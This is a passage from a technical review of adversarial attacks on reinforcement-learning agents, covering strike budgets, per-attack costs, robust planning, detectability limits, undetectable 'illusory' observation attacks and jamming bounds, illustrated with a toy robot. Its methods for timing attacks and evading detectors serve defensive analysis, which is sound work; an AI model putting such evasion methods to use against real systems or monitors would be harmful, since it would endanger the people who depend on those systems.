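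The test was an unprotected left turn in a traffic simulator, with episodes of up to 30 steps and four victim policies, each trained differently. Without an attack, the policies collided in 0% to 20% of episodes. The timed attacker caused collisions in 88% to 98% of episodes, using 2.0 to 3.4 attacks on average. An attacker that attacked at every step caused collisions in 79% to 100% of episodes, using 17 to 23 attacks, which is fewer than 30 largely because a collision ends the episode.

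An attacker allowed only a few strikes gets little experience of their effects, and its training can become unstable, as Fan, Lei and Chang note in *Sharpening the Spear* (2025). They train a network to imitate recordings of successful attacks, then use it to guide the new attacker until it performs well without help. If a learned timed attack performs poorly, the reason may therefore be poor training rather than a robust victim.

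A budget can also be measured in resources instead of strikes. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives each of several attackers its own budget and each pairing of attacker and victim its own cost. The unspent budgets replace k in the state, and the calculation again runs backwards from the end. In a five-step example with two attackers and two victims moving around a circle of three places, the best attack cut the victims' reward to about 51% of its normal level, which was about 61% of their reward under random attacks.

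Lu and colleagues contrast this with a budget that is refilled at every step, as might happen if the attacker ran on harvested energy. Such an attacker cannot save resources for later, so it has no reason to wait for a better moment and only has to divide each step's resources among the victims. In that example, the reward fell to about 28% of its normal level, but this figure is not comparable with the earlier one because the budgets and the chances of success were different.

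### A price per attack

Instead of limiting the number of strikes, a model can charge the attacker a price c for each one. The attacker then minimizes the victim's return plus c times the number of strikes. Let W(s) be the lowest value of this total from state s onward:

wait = Σ π(a | s) Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γW(s′) ]

strike = c + min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γW(s′) ]

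W(s) = min(wait, strike)

The count has disappeared. One value per state is enough again, and the attacker's best choice depends only on the current state.

At each ordinary step, a strike takes 1 point from the robot without changing where it goes next, so the strike is worthwhile only if c is less than 1. On the bridge, with c above 1, waiting leaves the robot with 3 points and a strike gives −10 + c, so the attacker strikes if c is less than 13. For any c between 1 and 13, the attacker therefore strikes only on the bridge, and the return is −8. If c is below 1, it also strikes at steps 1 and 2, and if c is above 13, it never strikes.

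In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) analyse both a penalty for each action and a limit on the number of actions. Their work covers penalised actions in general, such as trades that incur fees or manoeuvres that use fuel. They prove that repeatedly applying an equation like the one above converges to the best policy, and that the agent should act exactly where the value of acting now, minus the penalty, equals the value of the best available choice. When the number of actions is limited, they add the number remaining to the state, as in the table for the robot.

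In one experiment by Mguni and colleagues, a car drove along a lane with three zones and received a penalty for going too slowly, which differed by zone. Each use of the accelerator also incurred a penalty, part of which was fixed. As the researchers raised the fixed part, the car increasingly saved its acceleration for the zone where the penalty for slowness was largest.

However, a penalty c for each strike cannot reproduce every result of a budget. In the robot example, no penalty makes exactly two strikes the attacker's only best choice. At c = 1, two strikes are as good as one or three, whereas a budget of two leads the attacker to make exactly two. The difference matters more when strikes do much more damage in combination. Suppose a different robot has a return of 5 without an attack, 4 after one strike and −8 after two. The attacker will make two strikes if the penalty is below 6.5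 and none if it is above. No penalty leads to a single strike, so a study that used only penalties would never show what an attacker with one opportunity could do.

In a random environment, a penalty per strike also does not guarantee a maximum number of strikes, because the attacker will strike more often in an episode where dangerous moments happen to be common. A penalty therefore suits an attacker who loses something with each strike, while an attacker who can make only a limited number of strikes is better modelled with a budget.

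### Lightning does not strike twice

So far, the victim's policy has been fixed, but a defender who knows that the number of attacks is limited can also plan around that limit. The mathematics for this predates the attacks on neural networks. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) considered a decision-maker whose model of the environment may sometimes be wrong. Earlier methods assumed that the model could be wrong everywhere at once, which made the resulting policies too cautious. Mannor and colleagues instead let the environment depart from the model at most D times.

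They treat the problem as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the moments of departure. With t for the step and d for the number of departures left, the value is

v(t, s, d) = max over a of min( normal, deviate )

where "normal" is the expected reward plus the future value when the model is correct and d is unchanged, and "deviate" is the worst result that a permitted departure can produce, followed by a future with d − 1 left. When d = 0, only "normal" is available. Compared with the attacker's equation, this one has an extra maximum, because the decision-maker now also chooses its actions. The computing time grows in proportion to D and to the number of steps, not exponentially.

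The best policy in this model depends on how many departures have already happened. Suppose the five-step robot can stop safely just before the bridge and keep the points it has earned, and the attacker has one strike and cannot interfere with the stop. If the attacker has already used the strike, the robot should cross, which is worth 3 more points. If not, it should stop, because crossing would bring −10. The attacker's best plan is then never to strike. The robot will stop with 2 points because the attacker still can strike, whereas an early strike would let it cross safely and finish with 4.

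This result depends on the robot knowing whether the strike has happened. Grand-Clément restated the model in November 2026 as a game in which both sides see everything, and calls this a significant departure from the usual robust models, where the decision-maker sees only states and its own actions. A single surprising outcome may be bad luck rather than a change in the probabilities. Mannor and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when a visible event such as a storm or a market crash accompanies the change, or when the change produces outcomes that would otherwise be very rare. A robot may be able to detect an attack on its actions by comparing the command it gave with the movement that followed. It usually can't detect a carefully altered camera image, because the attacker designs the image to look normal.

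The timing of departures also has to respond to events for the model to be tractable. In a second version, Nature must choose in advance which states will be abnormal, and the decision-maker cannot observe the choice. Mannor and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even for very simple kinds of departure, although it remains tractable if only the rewards can change. In the version where both sides respond to events, the past affects the future only through the count of departures. Grand-Clément places this model in a wider family, called k-rectangular, in which past departures can leave at most k different sets of possibilities for the future (this k is not the number of remaining departures). A limit of K departures gives K + 1 such sets, one for each number of departures that may remain.

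### Why planning an attack is easier than planning a defence

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the attacker's problem beyond observations. They divide each time step into four moments, at which the attacker may change, in turn, the environment's state, the victim's observation, the victim's action and the victim's reward. A set B defines which changes are feasible at each moment.

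They combine a fixed victim and the environment into one larger decision process, as Zhang and colleagues did for observations alone, and call it the meta-MDP. Its states record what has happened so far within the current time step: first the environment's state alone, then adding the observation, the action and finally the reward. Its actions are the changes that B permits. The attacker receives its own reward once every four moments, so the discount factor at each moment is γ^(1/4), which multiplies to γ over a full time step.

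The meta-MDP is larger than the original problem, but only by a polynomial factor when the number of possible rewards is finite. Standard planning algorithms therefore find an optimal attack in polynomial time. An attacker who does not know the environment or the policy can learn an optimal attack by interacting with them a polynomial number of times.

McMahan and colleagues do not limit the number of attacks, because B depends only on events within the current step. Such a limit is easy to add by recording the number of attacks remaining, k, in every state and allowing no more changes once k reaches zero. This multiplies the number of states by Γ + 1, so planning the attack remains tractable whenever Γ is no larger than the length of the episode.

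The defender must choose the policy that performs best when the attacker responds to it in the most damaging way. If the attacker can falsify observations, even finding an approximately best defence is NP-hard. The defender has to act without knowing the true state, which the attacker knows and can plan from. McMahan and colleagues point out that the defender's problem is as hard as planning in a partially observable environment, even if the attack is fixed and the defender knows it.

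Without false observations, the defence becomes manageable in some important cases. If the victim sees the full state and the attacker simply wants to minimize its reward, a best defence can be found in polynomial time against attacks on states and actions. Attacks on rewards can be included when there are finitely many possible rewards. For episodes of fixed length, this also holds for attackers with other aims. Against attacks on actions by an attacker who wants only to minimize the victim's reward, the defender works backwards through the episode using

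V(s) = max over a of min over a† in B(s, a) of [ R(s, a†) + Σ T(s′ | s, a†) V(s′) ]

where a† is the action that the attacker substitutes for a, and R(s, a†) is the expected reward for it. The defender gains nothing by randomizing, because the attacker sees each action before changing it. In the blended-action model of Tessler and colleagues, by contrast, unpredictability can help. Adding a count of remaining strikes to this equation gives the same structure as the lightning model.

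McMahan and colleagues show the difference a defence can make on a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava. The victim has 20 steps, earns 1 point for each step at the goal and loses 20 for each entry into lava. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions. The ordinary best route earns 3 points but passes through one of those regions. The best attack on observations reduces the return to −100, and the best attack on actions reduces it to −160. The best attack on states merely keeps the victim from the goal, for a return of 0. The defended policy passes between the two regions and still earns 3 points.

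That defence works because the defender knows where attacks are possible and has a safe route of equal value. It also allows for any number of attacks. The number would matter much more if every good route passed through a region where attacks are possible.

### When the number of attacks is unknown

One objection to assuming a budget is that defenders do not know how many attacks a real attacker will make. A defender who plans for three attacks has no guarantee against a fourth, whereas a bound derived by assuming an attack at every step holds for any number.

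A defender does not need to assume one number of strikes, however, because computing V(s, 3) also produces V(s, 2), V(s, 1) and V(s, 0). Together these values form a curve of return against the number of strikes. For the robot, the returns for zero to three strikes are 5, −8, −9 and −10. The first strike does 13 of the 15 points of possible damage, so it matters most whether the attacker can strike at all. If the bridge were an ordinary step, every strike would do the same damage, and an error in the assumed number of strikes would cause a proportional error in the predicted damage.

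Driving experiments by Fan and colleagues provide some evidence that the exact limit can matter little. For one of the victims, they trained attackers with limits from 5 to 10 strikes. The average number used stayed between 2.6 and 3.6, with no clear trend, and the collision rate ranged from 86% to 94%, so overestimating the budget would hardly have changed the conclusion. But a collision ended the episode and gave the attacker all the reward it could get, so it had no reason to continue. An attacker trying to delay traffic all day would probably use every strike available.

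When chance determines how often an attacker gets an opening, the limit can come from a probability. For departures that occur independently at each step, Mannor and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ their number does not exceed

A + (ℓ/3) [ 1 + √(1 + 18A/ℓ) ]

where A is the expected number and ℓ is the natural logarithm of 1/δ. If each of 100 steps offers an opening with probability 0.02, then A = 2, and for 95% confidence the formula gives 6.6. A defender could therefore plan for six strikes. This is a cautious allowance, because the calculation lets the attacker place all six freely, while a real attacker would have to use openings when they came. It fails if openings come in clusters, as they would for an intruder who keeps control of a network once inside.

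Mannor and colleagues also tested what happens when the planned number is wrong, using a simulated shop that faced random rushes of customers over 100 days. Policies that allowed for about the expected number of rushes performed nearly as well as the best policy that accounted for the chance of a rush. Policies that allowed for none, or for one every day, did worse. The test supports planning for a moderate number of departures, but it does not show how the policies would perform if an opponent, rather than chance, determined the days.

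Using a penalty per attack instead of a limit on the number of attacks replaces one unknown value with another. This is an improvement only if the conclusion holds over a wide range of penalties. It does for the robot, since any penalty from 1 to 13 leads to the same attack.

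## Limits set by detection and physical access

A budget of three attacks counts a glaring intrusion and a barely measurable one equally. It also doesn't explain why the attacker would stop at three, since many attackers could continue for as long as they have access and go unnoticed. Someone altering a robot's camera images might get away with a hundred slight changes but lose access after one that shows a wall where the robot expects a door. On this view, a model should derive the number of attacks from the risk of detection and the limits on access.

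### Why a per-step cap does not measure visibility

Researchers often justify capping the size of each change by saying it keeps the attack hidden. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, reject this justification because a cap takes no account of how the victim checks its data or how the environment normally behaves. Their attacker alters the victim's actions, and the victim sees the resulting states but not the altered actions. If a machine always responds to a command in the same way, even a slight alteration causes a movement that the original command could not have caused. On a boat in rough water, the victim might mistake the effect of a much larger alteration for that of a wave.

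They therefore compare probability distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as data from P become easier to distinguish from data from Q. It is infinite if P can produce an outcome that is impossible under Q.

If a measurement has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and an attack shifts its average by δ, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²). With σ = 0.2, tripling the shift from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies the divergence by nine, from 0.125 to 1.125.

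### How long detection takes

Russo and Proutiere define the information rate of an attack as

I = average of KL( P_attacked(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) )

where P(· | s, a) is the normal distribution of the next state after the victim chooses action a in state s, and P_attacked is the distribution under attack. The average runs over the states the victim visits during the attack and the actions it chooses there. An attack is ε-stealthy if I ≤ ε.

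The rate I measures how much evidence the victim gains per step. If the defender accepts one false alarm every N steps on average, the worst-case expected delay before detection is at least about ln(N)/I steps when N is large. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, this bound is about 74 steps for an attack with I = 0.125 and about 8 for one with I = 1.125. The standard CUSUM test approaches this bound. At each step, it adds to a running total the logarithm of how many times likelier the latest transition is under attack than in normal operation, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. CUSUM requires a model of the attack, but a related test estimates the attack from the data.

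Because I is an average, it combines tempo and magnitude. Attacking one step in ten with a divergence of 1 gives the same rate as attacking every step with a divergence of 0.1.

Russo and Proutiere give an upper limit on how much value an attacker can destroy. The limit depends on how much a changed action can alter the next state, not on the victim's policy. They infer that some environments may have no robust policy, and that detecting attacks may be the better defence there.

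Defenders can use their framework to compare policies. For any level of average reward, a linear program finds the least detectable attack that reduces the victim's reward to that level. A policy is safer if every damaging attack on it is easy to detect. Because the program uses an upper bound on I, the real attack may be harder to detect than calculated. In a simulated inventory problem, an attack designed around the information rate took roughly three times as long to detect as a distance-capped attack that did similar damage.

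### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, apply a similar limit to false observations. Let ρ be the normal distribution of everything the victim observes and does in an episode, and ρ_ν the distribution under attack ν. An ε-illusory attack solves

minimize the victim's expected return, subject to KL(ρ, ρ_ν) ≤ ε

This constraint covers whole trajectories, so individually plausible observations can still violate it if they do not fit together. The normal distribution is its first argument, the reverse of the order in the information rate. A small ε therefore makes normally impossible observations rare but does not rule them out.

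The constraint limits every detector, including ones the attacker has never seen. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the defender accepts false alarms in 3% of normal episodes. The inequality that Franzmeyer and colleagues take from hypothesis testing then implies that no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacked episodes. If the same attack continues over ten independent episodes, the divergences add up to 1 and the limit rises to about 69% for a detector that pools the evidence, so defenders benefit from keeping records across episodes.

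Pooling does not help against a perfect illusory attack, which changes what the victim observes but has ε = 0. Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step task that starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim's expected return is 1 without an attack. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces it to 0, but the victim then sees state 1 twice as often as it should. A perfect illusory attack reports the wrong state whenever the true state is 1 and half the time when it is 2. The victim still sees state 1 a third of the time, so its observations contain no evidence of the attack. Its expected return is 1/6 rather than 0, so the undetectable attack does less damage.

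In experiments on simulated control tasks, avoiding detection similarly reduced the damage an attack did. On a pendulum task with a per-step cap of 0.05, a detector flagged about 76% of episodes under an ordinary attack, which was not designed to avoid detection, and none under an ε-illusory attack. The victim's average reward was −797 under the ordinary attack and −524 under the illusory one. With a cap of 0.2, the detector caught nearly all the ordinary attacks across four tasks and very few of the illusory ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues had matched ε to the sensitivity of this detector, so a better detector might have caught more. Ten human volunteers also failed to reliably distinguish illusory attacks from normal behaviour, but a group this small could easily miss a real difference.

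These results matter most for large changes, because hardening the policy did little against them. Adding random noise to observations, a defence called randomized smoothing, improved performance under attack by an average of 61% when changes were capped at 0.05, but by only 15% when the cap was 0.2. Training against a learned attacker improved it by 10% and 8%, respectively.

Analysing the victim's observations cannot expose a perfect illusory attack, so the defender needs information from outside the attacked channel, such as from a second sensor or tamper-resistant hardware. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that false observations that fit the victim's history perfectly are hard to detect without access to the true states.

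### Timing and size from a single limit

A limit on the divergence over a whole episode sets a total that an attacker can divide among the steps. The divergence between two distributions of sequences is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, given what came before, and a step that looks exactly as it normally would adds nothing.

Suppose a monitor estimates the shift in each of the five-step robot's observations, with an independent random error of standard deviation 0.2. Forcing an error requires a shift of 0.1 at an ordinary step, which adds 0.125 to the total divergence, and a shift of 0.3 on the bridge, which adds 1.125. The table gives the most damaging fixed set of strikes at several limits on the total divergence.

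| Limit on total divergence | Most damaging strikes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 5 |
| 0.125 | One ordinary step | 4 |
| 0.5 | All four ordinary steps | 1 |
| 1.125 | The bridge | −8 |
| 1.25 | The bridge and one earlier step | −9 |
| 1.375 | The bridge and both earlier steps | −10 |

The limit determines both the number of strikes and the per-step cap, neither of which the model sets directly. Relaxing the limit from 0.5 to 1.125 reduces the number of strikes from four to one but increases the damage, so ranking these two attackers by strike budget would wrongly rate the less damaging one as stronger.

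Magnitude stays low because the attacker gains nothing from a shift larger than needed to force the error. If harm grows in proportion to the shift, the attacker uses the budget better by making small changes at many steps. Four shifts of 0.1 do the same harm as one of 0.4, but add 0.5 to the divergence rather than 2. A detection limit therefore leads to sparse attacks when a few moments account for most of the possible harm, and to frequent slight ones when harm builds up gradually.

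An attacker can do more damage under the same limit by randomizing. With a limit of 0.5, the attacker could strike the bridge in four out of nine episodes, chosen at random. The divergence of this mixture is at most 4/9 × 1.125 = 0.5, and the average return falls to about −0.8, compared with 1 for the best fixed plan. Russo and Proutiere likewise find that deterministic attacks are generally not optimal under their constraint. Testing a policy only against fixed attack patterns can therefore underestimate the danger.

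Illusory attacks can also require a high tempo. After a false observation, a sudden return to the truth may look to the victim like an impossible jump, so the attacker may have to continue the deception for the rest of the episode. The false state may also be far from the true one. A detection limit therefore leads to low magnitude and sparse timing in only some environments.

### Partial control of another agent

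Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker who meets resistance when trying to take over a second agent in the victim's environment. At each step the attacker controls that agent with probability ε, so ε = 1 gives full control. The random takeover of Tessler and colleagues works the same way, except that the agent taken over is the victim itself.

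Limited control restricts both the harm and the visible change in behaviour. With rewards between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues prove that

loss in the victim's value ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

shift in visited states ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ)

where the shift is the sum, over all states, of the changes in how often each one occurs, with later visits discounted. Its largest possible value is 2. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10, and the shift is at most 0.18. With γ = 0.99, the corresponding limits are 200 and 1.98. No policy can earn more than 100 in that case, so the limit on the loss is useless and the limit on the shift nearly so.

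In simulated sumo matches, an attacker with ε = 0.2 changed the distribution of states much less than an attacker with full control who won equally often. But this distribution only measures how often states occur, so a defender who checks their order may still notice an attack that barely changes the distribution.

A model of the environment's physics does not help the defender much, because the second agent's actions still have their normal effects. The victim could still compare the transitions it experiences now with those it usually experiences, averaged over the second agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two is no larger than the difference between the second agent's normal and altered policies.

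They also offer a defence in which the attacker learns much faster than the victim during training, so the victim always practises against a nearly worst-case opponent. When the policies are tables of probabilities, the victim's worst-case return, averaged over training, provably approaches the best achievable for the chosen ε.

### Bounds on the frequency and duration of jamming

Physical access can limit an attacker even when no one is monitoring for attacks. For example, a jammer transmits noise to block a radio link, but protections such as filtering limit how often and for how long it succeeds.

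De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, study a controller that exchanges measurements and commands with a machine over such a link. During jamming, the machine continues to follow the last command it received. They assume nothing about the jammer's strategy or knowledge, only that in every interval of length t

number of times jamming starts ≤ η + t/τ_D

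total time jammed ≤ κ + t/T

Over long periods, jamming starts at most once every τ_D seconds on average and occupies at most a fraction 1/T of the time. The constants η and κ allow for short bursts.

In one of their examples, jamming starts at 3, 9 and 18.5 seconds and lasts 3, 4 and 1.5 seconds, respectively. This pattern satisfies both bounds with τ_D = 10, η = 1.5, T = 2.5 and κ = 3. For instance, the bounds permit 3.5 starts and 11 seconds of jamming in the first 20 seconds, and the pattern has 3 starts and 8.5 seconds.

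Neither bound is enough alone. Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, point out that momentary pulses could block every transmission without violating a limit on duration, since they take up no time, and that a single jam could last for ever without violating a limit on frequency. De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, needed only the duration bound because they analysed an idealized system that resumed communication the instant jamming stopped.

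The 2015 paper proves that the machine remains stable, meaning that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations, if

Δ/τ_D + 1/T < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂)

Here ω₁ is the rate at which a measure of the machine's deviation from its target shrinks when commands get through, ω₂ is an upper bound on its growth rate when they do not, and Δ is the longest wait between attempts to communicate during jamming. The machine may have to wait up to Δ after each jam ends, so the left side of the condition is the largest long-run fraction of time, f, without fresh commands. The measure shrinks over the long run when (1 − f)ω₁ > fω₂, which rearranges to the condition above.

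If the deviation can grow four times as fast as it shrinks, f must be below 1/5. If attempts occur every 0.1 seconds (Δ) and a new jam starts every 2 seconds on average (τ_D), Δ/τ_D is 0.05, so jamming may occupy just under 15% of the time. The condition can be very conservative. In the paper's numerical example, it allowed jamming for about 3% or 10% of the time, depending on the controller, but a simulated system stayed stable with jamming about 42% of the time.

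Feng and Tesi raise the right side to 1, the best possible value, for a system in which only the link from the sensors is vulnerable. Their controller predicts the missing measurements and continues to send commands. Under their assumptions, the longest gap between successful transmissions is

(κ + ηΔ)/(1 − 1/T − Δ/τ_D) + Δ

For the bounds in the 20-second example, with Δ = 0.1, this comes to about 5.4 seconds.

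Stability is a weaker guarantee than a good return. De Persis and Tesi's stability condition does not include the burst allowances κ and η, but their limit on how far the machine can stray grows exponentially with both. One short burst may be enough to make a robot on a bridge fall, even if the long-run average is harmless. A designer of a policy with a few critical moments should therefore pay more attention to the burst allowances than to the averages.

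When transmissions happen at fixed times, an attack's duration can be measured as the number of transmissions it blocks, as in *Resilient Control under Quantization and Denial-of-Service* (2021). The number allowed grows with time, unlike a budget for a whole episode, so the same duration bound can apply to a system that runs for a minute or a year.

### What each limit requires

The three limits depend on different facts about the defender.

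| Limit | Needed to set the limit | Needed to calculate the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikes | A plausible maximum; nothing about monitoring | The victim's policy and the environment |
| Detectability | Tolerance for false alarms, length of monitoring and speed of response | The policy, the environment and the normal distribution of what the defender observes |
| Frequency and duration | How much jamming gets past the link's protections | How often the controller communicates, what it does without data and how fast the machine deviates |

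Limiting an attack by count or by duration can make little difference. For a jammer with constant power, the number of blocked time steps, the total jamming time and the energy used are proportional (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026, *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*).

A detectability limit requires the most knowledge and can also make the attacker's problem much harder to solve, because keeping an entire trajectory plausible requires the attacker to track everything the victim has observed and done, not just the current state and the number of strikes left.

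The main weakness of a detectability limit is that it assumes the defender is watching and can respond. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that victims may be unable to respond. An attacker has no reason to stay within ε if nobody monitors the system or the alarm comes too late. At a rate of 1.125 per step, detection takes about eight steps, but the robot falls from the bridge after one.

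## Separate parameters for tempo, magnitude and location

A detection limit ties the size of an attack to its timing, because both count towards it. In their 2023 survey, Standen, Kim and Szabo instead proposed a notation that gives each of the attacker's choices its own term. It specifies the steps under attack, the size of the change, and the inputs and agents affected. They proposed it after finding that the models in use could not represent most of these details.

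### The survey behind the gap claim

Standen and colleagues searched ten conferences in machine learning, multi-agent systems and computer security for work published since 2010. A search for reinforcement learning and attacks returned 160 papers, and one for multi-agent learning and attacks returned 88. They also collected 147 papers that cited a few well-known ones. This gave 350 papers in total. They kept papers that tested attacks on policies in use, or defences against such attacks, and rejected any with fewer than five pages or no experiments. That left 85 papers, of which 57 made up the final set.

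The survey cites 30 works that used the plain Markov decision process, the most common model, and seven that used the state-adversarial process of Zhang and colleagues. Standen and colleagues compared eight frameworks by which routes of attack each can represent. One of these, the DEC-POMDP, describes a team whose members each see only part of the environment and share a single reward.

| Framework | Altered observations | Altered actions | Altered messages | False messages from an agent | Opponent's ordinary actions |
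|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP, POMDP, DEC-POMDP | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stochastic game, with full or partial views | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random takeover, blended actions | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| State-adversarial MDP | Yes | No | No | No | No |

None of the eight covers altered messages, and none combines altered observations with several agents who have rewards of their own.

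The comparison fairly describes what each definition contains, but it overstates the neglect of timing. The survey lists the strategically-timed attack of Lin and colleagues under the plain MDP, even though their optimization problem has a separate variable for timing. A plain MDP can also describe an attack by treating the attacker as the agent, as Zhang and colleagues did in their proofs.

The selection of papers also matters, because rejecting work without experiments removes purely theoretical papers, where new formal models are most likely to appear. None of the ten conferences is on control theory, the field in which De Persis and Tesi had bounded the frequency and duration of jamming by 2015. The survey also lists a timed attack by Qiaoben and colleagues under a framework called the SS-MDP, but that framework is missing from the comparison.

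### Two games with an attacker written in

Both 2023 proposals extend the partially observable stochastic game, which has seven elements: the agents I, the states S, the transition function T, the observation function O and, for each agent, a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward function.

The observation-adversarial game (OA-POSG) adds four elements for each agent i. The tempo function Θᵢ determines whether the attacker alters the agent's observation in a given state. The magnitude Δᵢ is the most that any single number in the observation may change, so it is an L∞ cap. The scope function Σᵢ picks out which numbers may change in that state. The perturbation function vᵢ produces the false observation. The agent receives

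o′ᵢ = vᵢ(oᵢ, Δᵢ, Σᵢ(s)) if Θᵢ(s) ≤ α

o′ᵢ = oᵢ if Θᵢ(s) > α

Each agent has its own tempo function, so the attacker can target one agent or several in a given state, and the model has no separate term for the choice of agent. The game can represent altered messages if they are part of the receiver's observation, with Σᵢ limited to the numbers that carry them.

The action-robust game (AR-POSG) adds three elements for each agent, Θᵢ, Δᵢ and vᵢ. The environment receives

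a′ᵢ = vᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ, Δᵢ) if Θᵢ(s) ≤ α

a′ᵢ = aᵢ if Θᵢ(s) > α

The definition has no scope function, so it cannot directly limit an attack on a six-motor robot arm to one motor. Standen and colleagues saw no need for a game that included both false observations and altered actions, although they suggest that an attacker who combined the two might succeed with smaller changes to each. The model of McMahan and colleagues, from the same year, allows both in one time step.

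The survey uses the symbol α in both rules but does not define it for these games or include it in either list of elements. This looks like an oversight, because the survey lists α when it defines the random takeover model of Tessler and colleagues. The rules have two natural readings, which give different attackers. If Θᵢ(s) is a fixed score and α a threshold, the attacker makes the same decision every time the agent returns to a state. If Θᵢ(s) is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, α is the attack rate and the attacker has no control over timing. The survey's description of tempo fits the fixed score, but the action-robust game can reproduce random takeover, one of the models it is meant to extend, only if Θᵢ(s) is random.

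Blended actions also do not fit the survey's parameters exactly. With steering from −1 to 1 and a blend of α = 0.1, an attacker can change the steering by at most 0.1 when the victim steers straight ahead, but by up to 0.2 when the victim steers fully to one side. The survey replaces this varying limit with a single cap Δ on the distance between the victim's chosen action and the action carried out.

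### The version for attacks on messages

The survey appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in January 2025 as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their 2026 paper on communication, Standen and colleagues credit this version with a single framework, the Adversarial Partially Observable Stochastic Game (APOSG), whereas the 2023 text had separate games for observations and actions. They adapt the APOSG to an attacker who alters messages sent to one agent at a time.

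The adapted game has 14 elements. Eight describe the environment, including a shared set of possible messages. At each step, an agent chooses an ordinary action, which affects the next state, and a message, which affects only what the other agents know. The remaining six describe the attack:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Θᵐ(s) | Probability that the attacker strikes in state s |
| Δᵐ | Largest straight-line (L²) distance between a true message and its altered version |
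| Σₐ(s) | The agent under attack |
| k | Number of messages altered |
| Σₘ(s) | Which k of the messages that agent receives are altered |
| vᵐ | Function that turns a true message into a false one |

Making tempo a probability removes the ambiguity about α. A value of 0.2 in every state produces attacks at random steps, while values of 1 in a few states and 0 elsewhere produce a timed attack. The choice of agent also becomes explicit, but this allows only one victim per step.

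The eight environmental elements come from a DEC-POMDP with communication. The 2023 survey ruled out the ordinary DEC-POMDP as a model of attacks because its agents share a reward. The 2026 version avoids this problem by treating the attacker as a set of functions instead of a player.

Standen and colleagues use only part of this generality in their experiments. They compute a score from the victim's network and attack whenever it exceeds a threshold φ, so the probability of attack is always 0 or 1. They set the attack rate by calibrating φ on episodes without an attack. Like α, φ is not among the listed elements. They also use the score to rank the messages and pick the victim, so they choose tempo and location together, although the definition separates them.

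### The robot in this notation

Suppose the five-step robot observes two numbers, a distance that its policy uses and a battery level that its policy does not use. Let α be 0.5, and let Θ(s) be 0 in the states under attack and 1 in all other states. The function v forces a wrong action whenever Δ and Σ allow it.

| States under attack | Δ | Σ(s) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | Distance | 5 |
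| Bridge | 0.3 | Distance | −8 |
| Bridge | 0.2 | Distance | 5 |
| Bridge | 0.3 | Battery level | 5 |
| All | 0.2 | Distance | 1 |
| All | 0.3 | Distance | −10 |

An attack on the bridge fails completely if any of the three settings is wrong. The effect of each setting also depends on the others. Raising Δ from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the robot lose 13 points if the attacker strikes only on the bridge, 11 if it strikes everywhere, and none if it strikes only at step 1. An experiment that varies magnitude at one fixed tempo can therefore be misleading about how much magnitude matters.

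For the 2026 version, suppose a scout sends the robot the distance as a message. Then Σₐ(s) is the robot, Σₘ(s) is the scout, k is 1 and Δᵐ is 0.3. With Θᵐ equal to 4/9 on the bridge and 0 elsewhere, the average return is about −0.8. These settings give the randomized attack that did more damage than any fixed plan under a detection limit of 0.5. The 2023 definition cannot express this attack with a fixed score and threshold.

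### Describing an attack without limiting the attacker

Each row of the robot's table describes one attack. A defender needs to know the worst attack that a given attacker could carry out, which requires a set of permitted attacks and a minimum over that set. Zhang and colleagues define such a set as B(s), and McMahan and colleagues define a feasible set B. In the games of Standen and colleagues, Δ is a limit, but Θ and Σ are given, and the definitions don't specify which other tempo functions the attacker could have used.

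They also do not include the attacker's aim. The 2026 paper explains in its text that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible while keeping Δᵐ, k and the number of attacked steps small, to avoid detection. The framework has no way to convert between these three quantities, so it cannot rank one large change to a single message against small changes to five messages. Russo and Proutiere's information rate makes tempo and magnitude comparable by converting both into evidence per step.

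The attacker's aim can be the main unknown in a model. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) treat it as hidden information in a game with a continuous range of attacker types, each pursuing a different objective. They group attack policies to compute an equilibrium.

Standen and colleagues give no theorem for their frameworks and no method for finding the best attack or defence, partly because the frameworks are so general. Few useful results hold for every partially observable game with several self-interested agents. McMahan and colleagues narrow the problem before solving it. They treat defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker responds, and convert it into a game in which the two sides take turns. When the attacker's gain is exactly the victim's loss, the victim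 can then use standard planning or learning methods for such games. The same narrowing would also work for the observation-adversarial game. If all the agents' policies are fixed and the attacker sees the full state, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP.

### Budgets and bursts

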